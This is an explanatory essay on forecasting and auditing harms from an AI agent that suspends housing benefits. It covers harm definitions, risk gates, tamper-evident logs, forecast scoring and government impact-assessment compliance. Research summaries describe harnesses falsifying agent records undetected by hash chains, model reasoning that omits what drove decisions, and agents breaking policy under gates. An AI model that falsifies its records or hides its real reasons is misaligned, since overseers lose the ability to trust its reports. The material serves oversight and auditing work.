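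Counterfactual harm is hard to measure even with a good experiment, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without notice. Suppose the city gave notice to a random half of flagged households, and 20% of the households given notice fell behind on rent, compared with 30% of the rest. The lack of notice would have caused 10% of households to fall behind if notice never hurt any household, but that share could be as high as 30% if notice helped some households and hurt others. The experiment alone can't narrow this range.

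The definition can also miss harm that has more than one possible cause. Suppose a nightly program would have stopped the same payment a few hours later because of the same late payroll file. The household would have been no better off without the agent, so the agent counts as harmless. The nightly program would also have counted as harmless if it had run first, even though the household loses the money in either case.

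*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) avoids this by defining harm in terms of causation. As *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) summarises the account, a decision harms a person if and only if it causes the harm. The agent caused this payment to stop, regardless of what the nightly program would have done. The full definition also requires that the person ends up below a default level of wellbeing and that the action caused this outcome instead of a better one. If the default is what a household is entitled to, the six households are harmed, but the tenants who hid income may not be.

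*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also gives a formula based on the causal account. It estimates how often a different decision would have led to harm in cases where the baseline decision led to none. The estimate comes from the agent's internal model of the world, so an agent whose model omits landlords would miss any harm to them.

### Penalising an agent for its side effects

Some researchers have tried to limit side effects without listing everybody who might suffer from them. One method is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Besides its main task, the agent gets a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, it compares how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting with how well it could after doing nothing:

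penalty = |Q1(act) − Q1(do nothing)| + |Q2(act) − Q2(do nothing)| + …

Each Q is the best score the agent could expect if it pursued that extra goal from then on. Designers scale the penalty and subtract it from the agent's reward for the main task. An action that destroys many options will usually change how well the agent could achieve some of the extra goals, even if those goals were chosen at random. In small simulated grid worlds, agents trained this way learned to avoid side effects such as pushing a box into a corner where they couldn't retrieve it.

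For the benefits agent, one extra goal might be that a certain household receives its benefit next month. If the agent does nothing, it can still achieve this goal and scores 1.00. If it suspends the payment, it can reinstate it with one more step, so the score might drop to 0.99, a penalty of 0.01. If it closes the claim and the household has to apply again, the score might drop to 0.30, a penalty of 0.70. The method therefore distinguishes actions the agent can easily undo from those it can't.

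But it would miss most of the harm to the household. The penalty for suspending the payment is tiny because the agent could reinstate it at once, even though the agent will leave it stopped for two months. Each day the payment stays stopped adds no penalty, because the agent is doing nothing. An extra goal of keeping the tenancy would hardly help, because the agent could also protect the tenancy by reinstating the payment.

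The method also penalises improvements. If the agent found a missing bank account number and could then pay a household, the score for that goal might rise from 0 to 1, and the agent would get a larger penalty than it would for closing somebody's claim.

### Estimating the risk of a change from an agent's logs

A city that already runs an agent can also learn from its logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to estimate how a change to an agent would affect its risk before anyone makes the change. Its main example is a stricter gate. A second model scores the risk of each action, and the gate uses the score to allow the action, stop the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else.

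The method replays each logged run under the new rule until the new rule's decision first differs from the logged one. If the decisions never differ, the log already contains the result. If the new rule would have stopped the run, the organisation uses the value it declared beforehand for stopped runs. If the agent would have carried on after a refusal, the log doesn't record what came next. The organisation then has to find similar logged cases, restart the agent from a copy of its state saved at that point, or calculate the best and worst possible outcomes.

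The researchers tested this on an agent running commands in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They counted any command that broke a written policy as harm. They logged 7,200 runs without a working gate and estimated what would happen with two gates that let the agent retry. They had said in advance that they would approve a gate only if harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent succeeded in at least 37%, with a statistical margin on both. The 25% cap is also a hard limit, because extra success could not make up for exceeding it.

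| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after the reruns and in the live test | Reject | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision, but the reruns led to the same two decisions as the live test. With the log already available, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would have reached the same decisions, though the researchers worked out the size of that test afterwards. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run put gate 1 at 24.45%, just low enough to approve it, although the live test had rejected it.

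A log's contents matter as much as its length. For a gate that stops runs, the researchers could certify that harm would stay below 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. Without that field, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop. The benefits office has a similar problem if it records that a family fell behind on rent but not when, since the family may have been in arrears before the agent acted on its payment.

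Suppose the city wants to block every suspension that rests on a late payroll file. If each blocked case goes to an official, the city can use the old logs to find which suspensions the rule would have prevented. But if the agent can propose halving the payment instead, the logs contain no examples of that response, so the city has to test the rule.

Old logs are of little use when the supplier replaces the language model. In one test, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs. Telling the agent about the gate also made it abandon more runs than predicted from the logs. When two agents worked one after the other, both broke the policy four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, so multiplying their separate rates would have underestimated the joint risk.

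These tests used one family of fairly small models, and the results in the table measure how often harm occurs, not how bad it is. Suspending benefits for a household with savings and for the one with an eviction hearing would each count as one harmful run. The method accepts other measures of loss, so the city could count euros or evictions instead. But Zhao and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose a measure that favours approval, and recommend declaring the measure before seeing the results. The benefits office would therefore have to agree on the value of a lost home before anyone calculated whether the notice was worth €10,200.

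## Whether an assessment can be audited

Declaring a forecast in advance achieves little if the city can rewrite it afterwards. Suppose a family loses its flat in May, and its lawyer asks for the assessment behind the March suspension. The city produces a document that rates the harm as moderate. An auditor would have four questions about it:

- Did somebody write it before the payment stopped?
- Is the record complete and unaltered?
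- Was the forecast any good?
- Did it affect the decision?

The answers are largely independent. A city can prove beyond doubt that it wrote a worthless forecast on time.

The claim "We assess the impact of every suspension" is too vague to audit because it gives no period and doesn't identify the records that would prove it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what an organisation must settle before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The city could instead claim that, for every housing benefit its agent suspended in March, a signed assessment covering that household existed before the payment system received the order.

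Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim: contradicted, supported or undecidable. One suspension without an assessment contradicts the claim, provided the log that should contain the assessment is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor has to account for every suspension. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, if the city lost an hour of its log while moving to a new server, nobody can tell whether the assessments from that hour ever existed. This verdict is fair, but a city could benefit from losing embarrassing records, so it helps that Zhao has auditors report a lost log as a separate failure.

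### How a hash chain works

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice write a second file that has the same fingerprint. For the 40 suspensions, the city could use it like this:

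1. The assessor finishes the assessment and signs it with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed this exact text.
2. The city's software calculates the fingerprint of the signed assessment and sends it to an outside time-stamping service. The service returns a signed statement that it received the fingerprint at, say, 09:12 on 1 March. It never sees the assessment itself.
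3. The software writes the fingerprint and the time stamp into the log as entry 1.
4. When an official approves the suspensions, the software writes entry 2, which contains the approval and the fingerprint of entry 1.
5. When the payment system receives the order, the software writes entry 3, which contains the order, the list of households and the fingerprint of entry 2. Each later entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it.
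6. Every evening the city sends the newest fingerprint to somebody outside, such as its auditor.

As a formula, with H as the hash function:

fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

To check the log, the auditor repeats these calculations from the first entry onwards. If somebody changed "severe" to "moderate" after the eviction, the assessment would no longer match the fingerprint in entry 1. Changing that fingerprint to match would move the mismatch to entry 2. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) states that altering a past record "invalidates subsequent entries". The auditor would learn where the mismatch starts, but not who made the change, and could recover the original wording only from a copy.

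A person with full access to the log could recalculate every later entry and make the chain consistent again. The sixth step guards against this. In *aiAuthZ*, a paper on a gateway that authorises agents' actions, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges that an auditor can detect a complete rewrite only if the latest fingerprint is also stored outside the log. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes software that sends the user a signed checkpoint after every record, with the number of records so far and a fingerprint of them all. The benefits office could print a similar code on its letters to tenants. If someone later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the codes on the 40 letters.

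The time stamp proves only that the assessment existed by 09:12. To show that it came before the suspension, the auditor also needs the time of the suspension from a clock that the benefits office doesn't control. With time stamps alone, the city could also stamp a harsh assessment and a mild one on the same morning and later produce whichever suited it. Chaining the suspension order to one particular assessment prevents that.

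| What somebody in the office does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one word of the assessment | The assessment doesn't match its fingerprint in the log |
| Changes the assessment and recalculates the whole chain | The chain is consistent, but its last fingerprint differs from the copy held outside |
| Writes the assessment after the suspension and backdates it | The outside time stamp is later than the suspension |
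| Leaves a suspension out of the log | Nothing, unless another record shows the suspension |
| Writes something false in the assessment from the start | Nothing |

### Records that are intact but incomplete

The last two rows show the main weakness of hash chains, including the one in BIAN's protocol. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this weakness on a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. They made the harness falsify its records of 28 coding runs, leaving out the AI model's reply in 14 and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14. The hash chain passed all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. The design of *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log, lists completeness as a non-goal.

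The remedy is a second record that somebody else keeps. Dai and colleagues kept a log that the harness couldn't reach, covering the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes that the harness started. They then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records, which exposed all 28 false records. In a more realistic test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, this method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

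Reading a log carefully is a poor way to detect whether someone has altered it. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A second model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The models were much better at working out from a record what had gone wrong with the agent's task, and one did so in 91% of runs. A reader can therefore give a convincing account of events from a doctored record.

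These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but comparing two records should be easier in a benefits office because the payment system already keeps its own list of stopped payments. If that list has 43 entries for the week and the assessments cover 40 households, the auditor knows which three cases to investigate.

It may still be unclear who stopped those three payments. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail system shows four. The log passes every check, but a person may have used the agent's account to send the fourth email, so the auditor can't say whether the agent broke the rules. The city could avoid this problem by giving the agent its own account in the payment system. It should also have a different team run that system, because a second record adds little if the same people can edit both records.

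### Coverage and fidelity

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how much an agent's record contains. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the record preserves for those actions.

coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions

fidelity = average, over the actions in the record, of (necessary details recorded ÷ necessary details)

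If the agent suspends 40 payments and its log contains 38 of them, coverage is 95%. Suppose an auditor needs five details about each suspension: the household, the amount, the evidence, the approving official and the time. If the log contains an average of three per suspension, fidelity is 60%. A log with 40 lines that all read "payment stopped" would have full coverage and almost no fidelity. Calculating coverage requires a count of suspensions from a source other than the agent's own log.

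A missing field in a log can matter more than many missing entries. If the log has no field for phone calls, an auditor can't determine from it whether the office called any household before stopping the money, however many other events it records. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rules that a program can check.

They also rank the protection of a record in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Protection can't reveal changes made before it was added. If the city began signing its log in June, the signatures wouldn't show whether somebody had changed the log in April.

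To test existing systems, Nian and colleagues ran a scanning program on six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the problems involved tools that accept input from the AI model without checking it. They argue, plausibly, that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they didn't measure coverage or fidelity in any of the six projects. The count of 617 may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 reported problems as probable false alarms.

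In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues had an AI model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the other framework partial credit. Even without tampering, SWE-agent left tool calls out of its ordinary record in 19 of 28 runs.

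Better records needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 sample attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The team built both this program and the scanner, and hasn't yet audited a complete system from start to finish.

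The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes auditability one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and that deployers protect the logs against tampering. These logs would help an auditor find out how the agent reached a flag. But the list doesn't include a forecast of who would be hurt, so a city could log everything on it and an auditor would still have no forecast to compare with what happened.

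European law has a similar gap. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, a requirement that applies to listed uses such as benefits from 2 December 2027. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and the technical standards for logging were still drafts in September 2026.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecast that gives probabilities can be graded once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is a common way to do this:

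Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose the agent gives each of its 40 flags a 15% chance of being wrong, and 12 turn out to be wrong instead of the expected six. Its score would be:

(12 × 0.85² + 28 × 0.15²) ÷ 40 = 0.2325

A forecast of 30% for every flag would have scored 0.21, the best score possible when all 40 flags get the same forecast.

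The agent may have made unusually many errors that week even if its true error rate is 15%. The flags share payroll files, so one late file can cause many errors at once. Weeks with 12 or more wrong flags could therefore be more common than the roughly one in 80 expected if errors were independent. An auditor should score several months of flags before concluding that the 15% is too low.

An assessor can do much better by finding out which flags are doubtful. Suppose ten of the 40 flags depend on the late payroll file, and seven of those ten are wrong, along with five of the other 30. An assessor who gave the ten a 70% chance of error and the others 15% would score 0.157.

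The score is much less sensitive to rare, grave harms. Suppose the agent wrongly suspends 312 households in a year and 16 of them lose their homes. A forecaster who gave each household a 5% risk of eviction would score 0.049. One who ignored evictions would score 0.051, which is hardly worse. The auditor should therefore also compare the 16 actual evictions with the total each forecast implied, which was about 16 for the first and zero for the second.

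### Who collects the outcomes

Somebody has to find out which flags were wrong, and the benefits office has reasons not to look hard. The easiest method is to count successful appeals, but this misses wrongly flagged households that don't appeal. The table shows what happens if only six of the 12 wrongly flagged households appeal and the office counts the other six as correct flags.

| Forecast for every flag | Score with all 12 errors counted | Score with only six counted |
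|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2325 | 0.1275 |
| 30% | 0.2100 | 0.1500 |

Both scores improve, and the worse forecast now appears to be the better one. The city would conclude that its 15% was exactly right, because six of 40 is 15%.

Someone outside the benefits office, such as the city's auditor, should therefore check a random sample of suspensions, whether or not the households complained. SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, already does something similar. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees it, says that every state reviews a monthly sample of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or terminated. The federal government also audits the states' data, according to *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026).

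The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) gives a national error rate of 44.52% for these cases in the 2023 fiscal year, with 9.34% in South Dakota and 80.88% in South Carolina. The agency's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* counts procedural mistakes as well as wrong decisions, so the rate is not the share of households that states wrongly turned away. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice counts as an error even if the denial was correct. For the benefits agent, the auditor should count the two kinds of error separately, because the 15% forecast concerns wrong flags, not badly written notices.

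Counting errors also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes them. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) reports that states face large penalties for payment errors but none for improperly denying or ending benefits.

Harm that follows a suspension is harder to track than a wrong flag. The auditor would have to contact the sampled households again after perhaps three and six months to ask about debts and evictions, and would need the dates, as the AGENT-RISK tests showed. Landlords and relatives who lent money do not appear in benefits files. If nobody asks them, their losses will be missing from the data, and an assessor who left them out will score better than one who predicted those losses correctly.

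Preventing harm also distorts the score. If an official reads that a family is likely to be evicted and cancels the suspension, the family stays in its home and the forecast looks like a false alarm. The auditor can still check in all 40 cases whether the flag was wrong, but should score eviction forecasts only for suspensions that went ahead, though these will mostly be the ones officials considered safer.

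### Whether the assessment affected the decision

Even an accurate forecast cannot inform a decision that the official has already made. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same log as technical events. They observe that organisations often scatter this information across emails, configuration files and other systems, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who authorised what.

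The most useful evidence that an assessment had an effect would be a change to the agent's plan. If the city kept the agent's original proposal with the final order, an auditor could count how many suspensions officials refused, changed or delayed, and check whether the reasons appeared in the assessment. For example, if the assessment recommended three weeks' notice and the payment system shows that the money continued for three weeks, the assessment probably had some effect. Officials who approved 2,000 suspensions unchanged, usually within seconds of opening the file, were probably not influenced by the assessment.

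These counts are easy to misread. Officials may refuse few proposals because the agent makes good ones, perhaps thanks to an earlier assessment that led the city to redesign it. A manager who knows that auditors count refusals could also raise the count by having the agent propose a few absurd suspensions for officials to reject.

An experiment would give a clearer answer without putting any real household's rent at risk. The auditor could give officials a set of closed cases from previous years, with the full assessment for a random half and only the agent's flag for the rest. If officials suspended 38 of 40 households in one half and 39 of 40 in the other, the assessments would have made little difference. The auditor could also add an invented family with an eviction hearing the next week and see whether anyone stopped the suspension, much as Anthropic's vendor tested programmers with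 dangerous commands.

An agent's written explanations are weaker evidence because its stated reasons may not be what drove its action. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which an AI model's written reasoning omitted important parts of its decision. Approval records are also limited because, as Zhao notes, even a properly authorised approval doesn't show what the person understood when giving it.

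### Who does the auditing

Canada has one of the more developed procedures for checking assessments before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first published in January 2025, applies to systems at Level II and above. Systems at Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, while those at Level IV need at least two, who must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private firms, and normally need five years of relevant experience.

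The reviewer first checks the answers in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) against the available documents and confirms the impact level. If the answers don't match the documents, the review pauses until the department resolves the discrepancy. The benefits agent's invented score, for example, fell to Level II because of 64 mitigation points. If a reviewer found that three of those points were for safeguards nobody had built, the reviewer would put the agent back at Level III, where a person has to make the final decision.

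The reviewer then examines data quality, fairness, privacy, security and recourse, among other things, and writes a report with recommendations. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The department prepares a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers both documents before launch.

The reviewer's independence is the weak point, because the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide lists payment, earlier work on the system and personal ties as possible conflicts of interest, and it warns against departments reviewing each other's systems. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. Because the review takes place before launch, it can't show whether the forecasts came true or whether officials considered them.

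Regulators are better placed to answer those questions because many can demand records. A regulator could compare the city's assessments with the payment system's list, and perhaps with the bank's. It would probably do this for only a few organisations a year, so it would need to pick some at random instead of waiting for complaints.

Outside researchers have less power but more freedom to choose their questions. Ojewale and colleagues credit external audits and investigative reporting with revealing discriminatory outcomes, but add that outsiders usually see little of an organisation's internal processes and logs. Outsiders wouldn't need much access to score forecasts. A university team could recalculate the city's scores, without learning anyone's name, from a table with one row for each suspension, giving the forecast, the outcome and a broad category of household.

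### Publication, privacy and retention

Publishing an assessment in full would make it easiest to check, but could hurt the people the assessment is supposed to protect. In a small city, neighbours might identify a family from a line about its eviction hearing and undeclared income. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a different view of the record for each kind of reader. Auditors would see policy versions, permissions and overrides. An affected person would see only the action that concerned them, the basis for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

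The benefits office could publish the system-level assessment, the error rate and the yearly scores. Each tenant would get the entry about their own household, and only the auditor would see all 40. *Agent Flight Recorder* supports this kind of arrangement by encrypting the contents of each entry and letting the organisation disclose entries one at a time. A tenant could then verify that her entry belonged to the chain without reading her neighbours' entries.

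Trade secrets justify less secrecy than suppliers may claim. The agent's supplier can reasonably keep its source code from competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding the share of flags that are wrong, which describes what happens to tenants. The city has a better argument for withholding the exact income difference that triggers a flag, because publishing it would show people how much income they could hide. An auditor could still check that threshold in private. Canada's guide allows a department to publish a plain-language summary of the peer review instead of the full report if security, intellectual property or privacy requires it, but the department must clearly justify doing so.

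An auditor would like the city to keep every assessment indefinitely, but data-protection law generally requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. Kodathala's gateway partly solves it, because it can erase an entry's encrypted contents without deleting the entry, so the chain remains unbroken.

A fingerprint of a short, predictable text such as "household 17: severe" isn't anonymous, since anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all the likely wordings and see which one matched. The city could prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and deleting that string along with the contents.

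Once the contents are erased, an auditor could still confirm that an assessment existed before the payment stopped, but could no longer read what the assessor had predicted. The city would therefore have to score its forecasts before the deletion date and keep the results without names.

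## Whether mandatory assessments are carried out and change decisions

An auditor can check the city's assessment only if the city wrote one. Several laws now require organisations to write assessments, and enough of the results are public to give a fair idea of how often organisations comply. There is much less evidence on whether an assessment has ever stopped or changed a project, which matters more to the 40 households.

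### The case against self-assessment

Critics argue that an organisation that assesses itself will define impact as something it can measure and tolerate. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish impacts from harms. A harm happens to people, such as a family losing its flat, and an impact is a measure that stands in for the harm, such as the share of the agent's flags that are wrong. The city could cut that share from 15% to 8% and report a large improvement while the families it still flags wrongly lose their homes.

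Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment doesn't hold an organisation to account unless somebody outside it can judge the assessment and demand changes. An American agency that does a privacy impact assessment assesses its own system and then declares the assessment adequate. A company that commissions a human-rights assessment decides for itself which findings to act on. Metcalf and colleagues expect such organisations to end up defining what the law requires of them, which Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call legal endogeneity. A company could eventually treat the duty as a formality, confirming that it has assessed the impacts without describing them to anyone.

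An assessment can follow a recognised method and still leave out a major harm. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human-rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, from which 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the United Nations principles faithfully and reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, their report never mentioned the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide twice, both times while describing something helpful that Facebook had done or could do.

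*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, adds that a system can do harm even when it works as its designers intended. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a mistake, and can frighten people away from a protest even when it is accurate. Similarly, an assessment built around the agent's error rate would miss any evictions among the 34 correctly flagged households.

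In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, law professor Selbst (2021) explains how a serious legal duty can turn into paperwork without anyone intending it. The law is vague, so a company works out its own way to comply, usually by appointing an officer, running a training course and designing a form. People then treat the officer and the form as proof of compliance, and eventually judges do too. Selbst takes this account from Edelman's research on employment law, which found that companies preferred to talk about diversity rather than discrimination because diversity was easier to present as good for business.

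He writes mainly about companies, but notes that public agencies also reinterpret rules to suit their main task. If the benefits office's main task is to recover overpayments, its staff may come to read "impact" as the number of appeals they will have to handle.

The critics can point to a discouraging precedent in environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required assessments and set ambitious goals for protecting nature. The US Supreme Court later treated the act as purely procedural, so an agency can proceed with a harmful project once it has properly described the damage. Selbst also cites a review of social impact assessments, which forecast how projects such as mines affect nearby communities. The review found that regulators had little capacity to check quality and that developers tended to produce assessments that only just met the minimum.

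### What assessments could still achieve

Despite all this, Selbst supports assessments. He gives them two aims: to make engineers think about harm while they can still change the design, and to leave a record that regulators can learn from. He expects companies to frustrate the first aim for some time, because the law has to leave them a lot of discretion. He argues that the second "does not require full compliance to be successful". For example, if 30 cities honestly described how payroll matching goes wrong, a regulator would probably learn little more from the 31st.

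Selbst also thinks engineers' attitudes could change gradually. Companies copy competitors they admire and hire people with the same professional training, so a habit that starts at a few leading firms can spread. Companies sometimes do more than the law requires. Pulp mills, for example, have spent significant sums on reducing smells they had no legal duty to reduce. But research on trucking found that social pressure achieves little without regulation in a fiercely competitive industry, and Selbst admits that nobody knows how common such voluntary efforts are.

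To keep the duty from turning into paperwork, he wants the law to set some concrete minimum results and leave only the rest to the organisation's judgement. For the benefits agent, one such minimum might be that no payment stops until the household has had 14 days' notice, which the city couldn't easily reinterpret.

His defence of the written record depends on regulators being able to read it, which Canada's rules make much easier than California's.

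### American federal agencies

The most detailed public record of compliance comes from the US government. Under memorandum M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to either meet minimum practices for their high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts agencies' answers in the official file for 2025. In that file, 41 agencies list 3,611 uses of AI and label 445 of them high-impact.

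| Practice | Completed or in place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Continuing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column looks worse than it is, because many of the blanks probably belong to systems that agencies didn't have to answer for yet. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) required answers only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including summaries of clinical data and a voice bot for call centres (Government Executive, 2026). By April it counted only 90 as deployed.

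Agencies had completed an impact assessment for 37 (29%) of the 128 uses that had an answer to that question. The file seems to reflect the position before the deadline, because it still lists two high-impact uses at the Environmental Protection Agency, which relabelled one of them in April.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. Veterans Affairs had answered all nine questions about risk for its 90 deployed uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department had retired one high-impact pilot, and its entries for the other two gave no information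 about appeals.

NASA told the reporters that its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The reporters could check the spokesperson's claim only because the inventory was public.

Other agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails doesn't normally decide anyone's rights. However, reclassifying a system takes far less work than assessing it, and the agency that would have to do the assessment also chooses the classification.

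Across the government, agencies exempted 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that many agencies argued that the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. Under that test, the city couldn't exempt the benefits agent by pointing to the official who approves its list.

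Formal waivers were much rarer than exemptions. FedScoop describes one in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Those two account for 169 high-impact uses, or 38% of the total. One of these uses is an app that law-enforcement officers use to photograph someone and match the face against a database. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had not completed the required impact assessments for its nine high-impact uses, which include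 facial recognition.

The agencies reported all these figures themselves. When an agency says it hasn't finished assessing a system in use, it is probably telling the truth, since it has no reason to make itself look worse. A status of "completed" is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how good the assessment was or who read it. Friedler was less confident about Veterans Affairs than the year before, because the department's original 2025 inventory included less information about how it managed risks than its 2024 inventory had.

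The lists may also be incomplete. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about each use in an earlier round, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. NASA's list grew from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, mostly because the agency changed what it reported. Readers could have learned very little about NASA from an assessment rate based on the 2024 list.

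### Canada's first assessments

Canadian departments have to publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs), so anyone can count them. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, found that departments had published five AIAs since the directive took effect in April 2019.

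They offered several explanations for the low number. The directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and many departments then had to move staff to the pandemic response. The directive was also unclear about when departments had to publish, and they thought many departments might not have known about it.

We can't calculate a compliance rate from five assessments without a list of the systems that needed one. A department publishes nothing if it has no such system, or if it wrongly thinks its system is out of scope. There was at least one sign that departments were missing assessments. Selbst notes that it was unclear how often departments completed the questionnaire when they should have, and cites a February 2021 newspaper report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said that National Defence had skirted federal rules on the use of AI.

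The government's general rules on compliance allow consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but at the time of the review the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive. These figures are from the scheme's early years, before the government tightened it, and the three officials expected the number to rise. Still, the figures suggest that naming a responsible official achieves little if that official hasn't heard of the duty and nobody follows up.

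### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment. An employer that uses automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the law also provides for civil penalties. As written, the law has most of what critics of self-assessment ask for: an outside assessor, publication and fines.

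New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the department had found one violation, but the comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that it had missed.

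The 17 are only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law. Still, both teams were looking for the same thing and the comptroller's team found far more of it, so a regulator's low count of violations can mean that it isn't looking properly.

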